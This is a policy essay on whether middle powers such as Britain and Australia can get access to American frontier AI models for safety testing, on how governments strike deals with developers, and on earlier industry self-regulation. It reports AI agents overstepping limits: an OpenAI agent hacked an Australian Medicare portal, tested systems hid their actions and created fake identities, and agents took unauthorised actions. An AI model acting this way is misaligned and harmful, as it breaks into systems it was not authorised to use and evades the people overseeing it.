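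*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a letter from Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, to Liam Byrne of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete acknowledged that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" when it came out. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American testers had seen them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so,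 the policy did not stop AISI from testing Astra, perhaps because American testers went first.

As Politico described it, the White House wanted to decide the order of testing, not to ban British tests. In practice the difference may be small, because foreign testers can't affect a release if the developer releases the model as soon as the Americans finish. AISI doesn't need long to test a model. In April it had results on Mythos in six days, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

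On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for a change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan (2026) told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had been working with developers and Washington "to retain access" for AISI. Most of the story came from newspapers and unnamed officials, and ministers confirmed only part of it.

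| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release | AISI's letter, relaying what Anthropic said |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back | Politico's unnamed sources and an unnamed British official |
| Washington reversed its position because of Narayan's lobbying | The Telegraph |
| Ministers held talks with Washington and developers about access | Narayan, in Parliament |
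| AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan, in Parliament |

The Indian Express noted that the word "retain" implies Britain never lost its access, and that ministers had not confirmed any wider loss. The one model Narayan named came from Google, but the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't establish that either company had resumed supplying new models or that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

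Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he cautioned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. He also credited the King's gathering at Dumfries House with helping ministers and executives talk.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when the first report appeared.

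Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more restrictions. He wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testers may look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If both men are right, Washington may exclude the better-equipped tester for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

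*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that once a government treats something as a threat to national security, a smaller group makes the decisions, with less debate and disclosure. In September, for example, British MPs learned of the reported request through an American news site.

### What AISI's tests have found

AISI's best-known test is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from looking for weaknesses to taking over the whole network. AISI estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

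A long chain of steps is hard to complete even for a fairly reliable system. Suppose every step were equally difficult and the model had one chance at each. A model that succeeded at 90 per cent of steps would finish the attack only about 3 per cent of the time, while one that succeeded at about 96 per cent would finish 30 per cent of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a model that almost always fails succeed often, and governments may get little warning.

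Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the test was a better measure of the danger to a poorly protected business than to a well-run bank. Even so, it gave Britain its own evidence on a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities.

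AISI has also tested AI systems' knowledge of biology and chemistry. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AI systems now outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

In tests that AISI described in August 2026, AI systems attempted cyber attacks, created fake identities and hid their actions without being told to, Eastern Eye reported. According to The Next Web, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in AISI's laboratory. This was evidence that the problem was not limited to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier. An outside body that tests several developers' models is better placed than any single developer to notice a fault the models share.

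### Has a foreign government's test changed a release?

Testing by foreign governments has led developers to change their products. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes.

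Evidence that such a test has delayed a release is much harder to find. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. When Anthropic postponed the next stage of its latest model in November, Amodei said the delay was meant to strengthen safety and did not attribute it to a finding by AISI. But AISI reports its findings to companies in private, so a developer might wait a few days to fix something AISI found and never mention it.

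In January an MP asked Narayan what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI found a serious risk that the model would help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AISI cannot block a release. In October Narayan told developers that "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but they could legally ignore this advice. If a developer disagreed with AISI about a serious risk, Britain would probably have to persuade Washington to intervene.

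### Using the models for defence

A government can test a model to learn what attackers could do with it, but it needs permission to use a model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. In two British pilot programmes, frontier AI helped officials find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 collections of government code in 18 departments. The government's central monitoring service had also cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan did not name the models in the statement to Parliament, so it is not evidence that departments could use Mythos.

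The European Union had to wait longer than AISI for Anthropic's strongest model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have. An older model is much better than none for finding weaknesses before an attacker does, but the EU remained a version behind American companies.

South Korea complained in July about notice and dependence. Kim warned that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. Governments often request access privately, so Britain, the EU and South Korea are unlikely to be the only ones to have raised it with Washington or Anthropic.

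A foreign government needs both the developer and the White House to agree before it can get access to an American model. After the June ban, American companies got Mythos 5 back first, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Good relations with Anthropic would not have been enough for a hospital in Canada or a power company in Japan to get it back at the same time. In September, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to give Mythos 5.1 to more partners at home and abroad.

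#### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments a different kind of use access. OpenAI helps a partner country build data centres and provides a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services. In return, the partner helps pay for the infrastructure and may invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. OpenAI said it would coordinate the programme with the American government. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner, and a project in Norway followed.

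A domestic data centre can keep sensitive records inside the country and reduce the risk that a broken cable interrupts a public service. But OpenAI still owns the model and supplies the updates. American export controls can also apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so the US government could probably restrict a model running in Norway. The programme does not by itself give a government's specialists the right to examine new models before release.

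### What else could a middle power do?

A middle power can keep relying on American developers and try to stay on good terms with them and the White House. This costs little and gives it the best models when it works. Britain got its access back within weeks without passing a law. But a government in this position must be careful about what it criticises. Ministers did not publicly criticise Anthropic for withholding Mythos 5.1, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with the company, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Access could also become tied to unrelated disputes. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might receive software earlier if it stopped being "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech.

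Several governments could bargain together. Ten other countries have set up organisations similar to AISI, and they could ask developers for the same access on the same terms. In November Britain and Norway committed only to explore sharing methods for testing AI and knowledge of its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The two ministers did not say what they would do if Washington refused access.

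Joint bargaining works only if members turn down better individual offers, and Britain negotiated its own exception in October. A larger group would also worry Washington more, because a secret is harder to keep when twenty governments know it than when only Britain does. Countries could reduce that worry by letting one trusted institute test a model and share only the results, although the other countries would then depend on it.

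A government could also make testing a legal condition of selling a model in its country. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that safety tests should be mandatory. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to examine models, but a law tied to market access has less force over a model its developer doesn't offer in that market. Such a law could also subject an American company to conflicting orders, with Britain telling it to hand over a model and Washington telling it not to. The company would probably obey Washington and delay the British launch, leaving British customers with an older product.

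Narayan has said Britain will "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, pointed out that his October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A modest law requiring companies to give notice of new models and report incidents promptly would be easier to obey than a demand for the model itself, and would give them less reason to leave.

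Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. Anyone can download their weights, so no foreign official can switch off a copy that a government already has, and the government's specialists can test it without permission. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Since the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had been doubling in less than five months, a government using open-weight models would be roughly one doubling behind.

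Both models come from Chinese developers, however, so a country might end up depending on China instead of the United States for future versions. It would also have to check the weights for hidden faults and pay for the computers to run them. Attackers can download the same models and remove their safeguards. A government that uses open models may keep up with ordinary criminals but remain exposed to attackers with access to the strongest closed models.

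Building models at home would give a country the most control, but it would also cost the most. On 2 December, Britain announced the first two winners in its £180 million programme to buy technology from small British AI companies. One will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and the other will try to make government computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Both projects could be useful, but neither involves training a rival to Mythos or Astra.

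British ministers want companies in Britain to make parts of the AI supply chain, especially hardware, that others would struggle to do without. A minister explained this aim, which is narrower than full independence, in the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Netherlands has such an asset in ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers need. If British companies made something American developers could not easily replace, Washington would have to consider what it might lose by withholding a model. Britain would be in a stronger position but would still depend on American models. New hardware companies would also take years to become that important.

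## Who can check what leaders and developers agree

Voters can judge an agreement between a leader and a developer only if they know about it. Supporters of direct talks think the talks make companies answerable because an elected leader questions them. Critics think the talks let both sides avoid scrutiny by settling in private what a legislature would have debated in public. Australia's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 provide evidence for both views.

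### The case for confidential talks

A leader can reach people whom other public bodies can't. Sam Altman discussed the breach of an Australian government website with Anthony Albanese within days of the prime minister's office learning about it, but declined to appear before the Australian parliament's committee on AI. A leader can also act the same afternoon, while a committee may need weeks to arrange a hearing.

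Governments and developers sometimes need to keep information private for security reasons. If a government announces a flaw in its website before anyone has fixed it, more hackers may try to exploit it. A company may also be more willing to describe a weakness in an unreleased model if it expects a minister to keep the details private.

Critics can still object that secrecy tends to outlast the reason for it. Once engineers have fixed the flaw, both sides may stay quiet out of embarrassment, because the developer would have to admit to customers that its agent misbehaved and the minister would have to admit to voters that officials failed to notice. The public knows what executives asked for at the closed G7 lunch in June mainly because unnamed sources spoke to a reporter.

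### The Medicare breach

Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's later description, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and had read parts of internal program files.

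OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low. The officials were much angrier about how long it took them to find out.

| Period (Australian dates) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had documented it by 12 August | 54 | Nobody at first, then OpenAI |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
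| Until Albanese's office heard on 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, officials |
| Until Albanese told the public on 24 September | 5 | OpenAI, officials and ministers |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

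Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Its staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and written to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. These reasons might explain a delay of a few days, but they are a weak explanation for 29 days, because a company can send a two-line warning before it finishes investigating.

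#### The contacts that already existed

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman in California in early September to discuss working together on advanced models. OpenAI had known about the data breach since August. Albanese flew to California on 18 September to meet technology leaders about online safety, a day before his office learned of the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) describes both trips.

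Other connections were commercial. iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff* reported that OpenAI was involved in a data centre project in Sydney, and that the previous October about 300 staff at the veterans' affairs department had begun testing a tool based on one of OpenAI's models.

The warning about the breach came from OpenAI's security team, through a public inbox, rather than from Altman when he met Marles. No public evidence shows that Altman knew about the breach at the time. But the meeting was an obvious opportunity to disclose it, which suggests that good relations at the top may not be enough to make a company candid.

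#### What Albanese did, and what officials wanted kept quiet

Albanese publicly named OpenAI and described the breach, as recorded in the transcript *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). He said he had a "very frank discussion" with Altman, who acknowledged "issues with protocols" at the company. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says* reports that Albanese would not say whether he had raised the matter with Donald Trump, whom he had met the night before. He also set up a task force, which would consider whether anyone had committed a crime.

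The government itself was less candid in the days before the announcement. On 18 September, staff in the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach first. Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer at Services Australia, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it "without mutual agreement".

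He had a security reason for waiting, because his team was still checking what else the agent had touched. But the portal had been offline for three days, and a briefing written that day also mentioned likely media interest. The public learned of McDonald's message only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, and Gallagher released almost 100 pages on 23 November.

#### What the committee learned

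Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for disclosing something it could probably have hidden, but his admission also shows how little the government could find out by itself.

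OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, which no government could do without the company's help. OpenAI has since become faster at reporting, and told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. On 10 November Albanese announced that frontier developers operating in Australia would have to report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties". A review of the breach also recommended a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia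 to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government accepted all of the review's recommendations.

Australia has not yet turned any of this into law. The law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had published no draft bill, start date or definition of which companies the rules would cover. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

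The parliamentary committee has since made more detailed proposals, which the same firm summarises in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Its 46 recommendations include a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident report to penalise that company, although they could still investigate independently.

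This protection would make companies less afraid to report, but it could also protect them too much. In the Medicare case, nearly everything the government first knew came from OpenAI, so a regulator might have struggled to build a case without using the company's report.

### When a request becomes a threat

In the United States, where Trump has preferred to make requests of developers rather than regulate them, the First Amendment places some limits on what officials may ask, because it protects speech from informal pressure as well as formal bans. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line courts must draw between persuasion and coercion.

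In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island state commission that had pressed distributors not to sell books it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to impose legal sanctions, as Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA* notes, but the Court found the pressure unconstitutional because the commission had relied on the threat of prosecution to suppress the books.

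In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo, who supervised banks and insurers in New York, had sent them letters urging them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described illegal coercion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may try to persuade "forcefully" but may not use state power to punish speech she dislikes, as quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). CBS News reported that Vullo's lawyer denied she had threatened anyone and said regulators routinely send such letters to warn companies about risks.

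Courts consider the official's authority, the tone of the request, any mention of consequences and how the recipient reacted. No single factor is decisive, according to The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*.

The White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 shows how hard this test can be to apply. No threat is on record, but Anthropic's best models were under an export order when OpenAI agreed, so OpenAI may have been persuaded or may have agreed out of fear.

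OpenAI would also have had to show that the request was aimed at speech. Officials wanted a delay because of what the model could do to computer systems, not because they objected to an opinion. The two cases would help a developer more if an official punished it for its views. Pete Hegseth's instruction that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic is much closer to Vullo. He used the company's business partners against it, and a judge found that he was retaliating for its criticism of the government.

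A president who asks politely for security reasons therefore has a lot of freedom. The two rulings protect people whom the government pressures, but they don't entitle the public to know what the government asked for. A company that agrees has little reason to sue, so a judge may never see the request.

### Regulation by deal

Two American law professors, Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, named this way of governing in *Regulation by Deal*, their 2009 study of the financial crisis. In 2008 the US government negotiated a series of deals to rescue or take over failing financial companies. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government’s response to the financial crisis*, the government's team was mostly investment bankers and pushed the limits of its legal authority. Dealmakers tend to treat a negotiated agreement as legitimate in itself,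 and often care more about finishing the current deal than about consistency with the last one.

A later paper, *The Dealmaking State* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2016), asks what would happen if a president governed by deals in ordinary times. An agency that writes a rule usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments, which a deal avoids. A deal also lets the government choose winners and losers, because the company that negotiates it gets terms that its competitors don't. But deals are fast, and the paper acknowledges that people who think rule-making has become hopelessly slow may see them as a remedy.

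In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted an export order in return for three commitments from Anthropic. He published no draft of the agreement and set no rule for other developers. OpenAI, which had a model with comparable hacking abilities, received a request instead, and its terms were not published.

Davidoff Solomon and Zaring suggest controlling such deals through transparency, delay and equal treatment of companies in similar positions. Lutnick could easily make the deals more transparent by publishing his letters with any sensitive passages removed. To treat companies equally, he could offer the same terms to every developer whose model passes the same test. Delay is harder to justify when a dangerous model is a week from release, though officials could act first and invite comments afterwards.

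The comparison with 2008 has limits. The government was putting public money into companies then, whereas with AI it is mostly granting or withholding permission. The financial panic also ended, but AI models improve every few months, so officials could describe each release as a new emergency and never return to ordinary procedure.

The courts may also be more active than they were in the financial crisis. Zaring (2014) asked why they had not responded to that crisis when the president and Congress had. Anthropic has already challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one of them.

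### What each side wants from the other

A government that wants a developer's investment has a reason to be lenient with that developer. Australia's Office of AI has to design the country's AI standards and also "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Strict standards may make the second task harder. The parliamentary committee wants Australian agencies to get early access to frontier models trained in the country. This is sensible, but it would give ministers another reason to keep developers happy.

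Owning shares in a developer would worsen this conflict. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. If the government held a similar stake in a frontier developer, officials who delayed a model's release would reduce the value of the government's own investment. They would also be tempted to treat the developer's competitors more harshly. Taxpayers would share the profits, and the government might learn more about the company. But an agency can obtain information through a legal duty to report, without having a financial interest in the company.

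Developers' executives also spend money supporting politicians. Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump, according to federal election filings. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. xAI now supplies models to the Pentagon.

When a president negotiates safety terms in private with his donors, voters have good reason to want to see the terms. Neither donation proves that a company received a favour. Executives may give because they already agree with a candidate, and OpenAI still had to delay GPT-5.6.

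Developers lobby other governments too. KBC reported that AI companies want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music. Anthropic sent Jeff Bleich, a former American ambassador to Australia, to the October hearings, where he said the company had "never tried to dictate" the country's copyright laws. The committee could question him about it in public, which it can't do with a private conversation.

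### Whom the public trusts

Many Americans doubt both parties to these agreements. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. About six in ten had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and nearly as many had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

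The survey is old and did not ask about Trump, who was not then in office, or about private negotiations. In a more recent poll, taken in August 2026 before Australians knew about the Medicare breach, 44 per cent of them saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

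### Inquiries, lawsuits and requests for documents

Legislators can examine an agreement without taking part in it. A US Senate inquiry is examining OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony. The majority party normally controls that power, so Democrats will be able to choose more of what committees investigate after they take over both chambers in January.

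A parliamentary committee has less power over people abroad. Australia's parliament had no practical way to make Altman fly to Sydney. British MPs had more success questioning their own officials. A letter to a Commons committee confirmed that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release.

The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the AI industry, can require companies to hand over information before it accuses them of anything. It generally keeps that material confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency publishes a report or brings a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also has a conflict of interest because he helps lead Trump's AI task force.

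Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request official documents, but the American law does not cover the president or his closest advisers. It does cover agencies such as the Commerce Department, though officials can withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information. CAISI's records fall under the law, but two former officials say the White House has asked CAISI's staff to brief it informally, and such briefings may leave few records to request.

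The judge's ruling in Anthropic's California lawsuit sets out months of exchanges between the company and the Pentagon. It is the most detailed public account so far of a negotiation between an American government department and a frontier developer. OpenAI has produced no comparable record of its agreement with the White House over GPT-5.6.

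## Earlier safety bargains in chemicals, nuclear power, gene research and social media

Between 1974 and 2019, chemical companies, nuclear operators, geneticists and social media companies all made public promises about safety, either before a law existed or to go further than the law did. These promises are old enough for people to have studied the results, which varied a good deal and depended mainly on who checked the promise and what a company lost by breaking it.

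### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The leak also hurt other chemical companies, because most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental promises that began in Canada. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

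The Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced the American version in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could have complied with a small cut in any kind of waste, including office paper.

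Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but ten years later it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

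#### Did members pollute less?

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme by comparing members with non-members, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme started. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members.

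The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They added up each facility's weighted releases and compared the total with what they estimated a facility of that size in that branch of the industry would normally release that year. The difference showed whether a plant was dirtier or cleaner than its peers. They averaged these differences for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

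Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they also polluted more for their size and type of business. A heavily polluting company has more to gain from membership because the programme's good reputation makes it harder for outsiders to tell it apart from a clean one. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen. They also mention that members may have looked worse because they reported their releases more carefully.

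Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap remained in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with its own earlier record, which removes lasting differences between companies. That test is weak, however, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

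Toxicity-weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years. The improvement accelerated after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme. The programme may have helped by drawing attention to them. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Michael Lenox credited the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

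Economists who later adjusted for the kinds of company that join found more mixed results. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent, but also reduced accidents by 0.7 to 3 per 100 plants each year, depending on the estimate. The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary code works best on dangers that already threaten the company itself.

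#### Adding outside certification

The association defended itself in 2002 by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced a modern management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 all members needed third-party certification.

Two studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification, though it should have been a large improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small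 effect, but they probably would have detected a dramatic one.

A likely reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without asking how much it pollutes. The same weakness could affect the Accord's auditors, who will also examine controls.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 39 per cent relative to output. Without a comparison with non-members, this doesn't show that Responsible Care caused the fall.

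### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, which criticised both the industry and the government. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which contains the commission's findings on the regulator, describes "serious inadequacies" in licensing and inspection. Licence applicants, for example, had to analyse only accidents in which a single system failed, but at Three Mile Island two failed independently.

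The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every company that operates or builds a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. The President's Commission suggested that INPO, or something like it, might run a programme of independent evaluations.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's standard account of what followed, draws on more than a hundred interviews. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. His explanation, reflected in the book's title, is that another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant, so each company had a strong interest in how the others ran theirs.

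#### How peer inspection works

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies' plants, who know from their own work what good maintenance or a well-run control room looks like. The team watches staff at work and compares the plant with written standards, often stricter than the law, in 15 areas. The company receives a report and a numerical score, and the team discusses its findings with the chief executive in person.

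These inspections need a lot of people and money. INPO has about 375 staff, including those on loan from the industry, and expected to borrow another 650 engineers for short assignments in 2025, according to its chapter in NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, 11 times CAISI's, and comes mainly from members' dues.

If a company ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last resort is to suspend the company's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) stated that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance. The rating agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), said that one insurer, owned by the companies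 it covers, "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the United States". The insurer sees INPO's evaluations, which affect what members pay for insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also backs up the system, since it licenses reactors, inspects them separately and can order a plant to close. If INPO learns of a violation that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure the NRC knows. King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Much like the testing agreements that AI developers have signed, INPO's agreement with the NRC is not an enforceable contract, but the NRC can act without it.

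#### Why it worked better

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have. By 2007 most plants had none in a year, and the typical plant's output had risen above 91 per cent. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of its 1980s level.

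INPO published these figures about its own members, and it wasn't solely responsible for the improvement. The NRC wrote new rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. Companies also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns more when it runs without interruption. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

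The regulator was sometimes more lenient than this account implies. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) complained that the NRC favoured the industry and had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. The recent record is better. Davies's *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (2026) reports that the NRC put five of 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories for 2025, a rating that brings extra inspections.

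King and Lenox point to three advantages INPO had over Responsible Care: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation reduced competition between them, and the government could punish a company that cheated. An electricity company with its own territory and regulated prices lost little by letting a neighbour's engineer study its control room, but OpenAI would lose much more by letting an Anthropic engineer watch it train a model.

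INPO also depends on secrecy. Its members may not share its reports with outsiders, because staff would speak less frankly if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. People living near a plant therefore can't read the most searching assessment of it and have to rely on the findings the NRC publishes. If an AI industry copied INPO's confidentiality without a regulator that published its own findings, the public would have no safety assessments to read.

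After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling. It thought the oil industry's reputation, like the nuclear industry's, depended on its worst performers, and that a government body could never match companies' technical knowledge. But World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that nuclear plants then stood on only 66 sites and belonged to 26 companies, which made the model harder to transfer to offshore drilling. On numbers alone, frontier AI looks more like nuclear power than like oil or chemicals.

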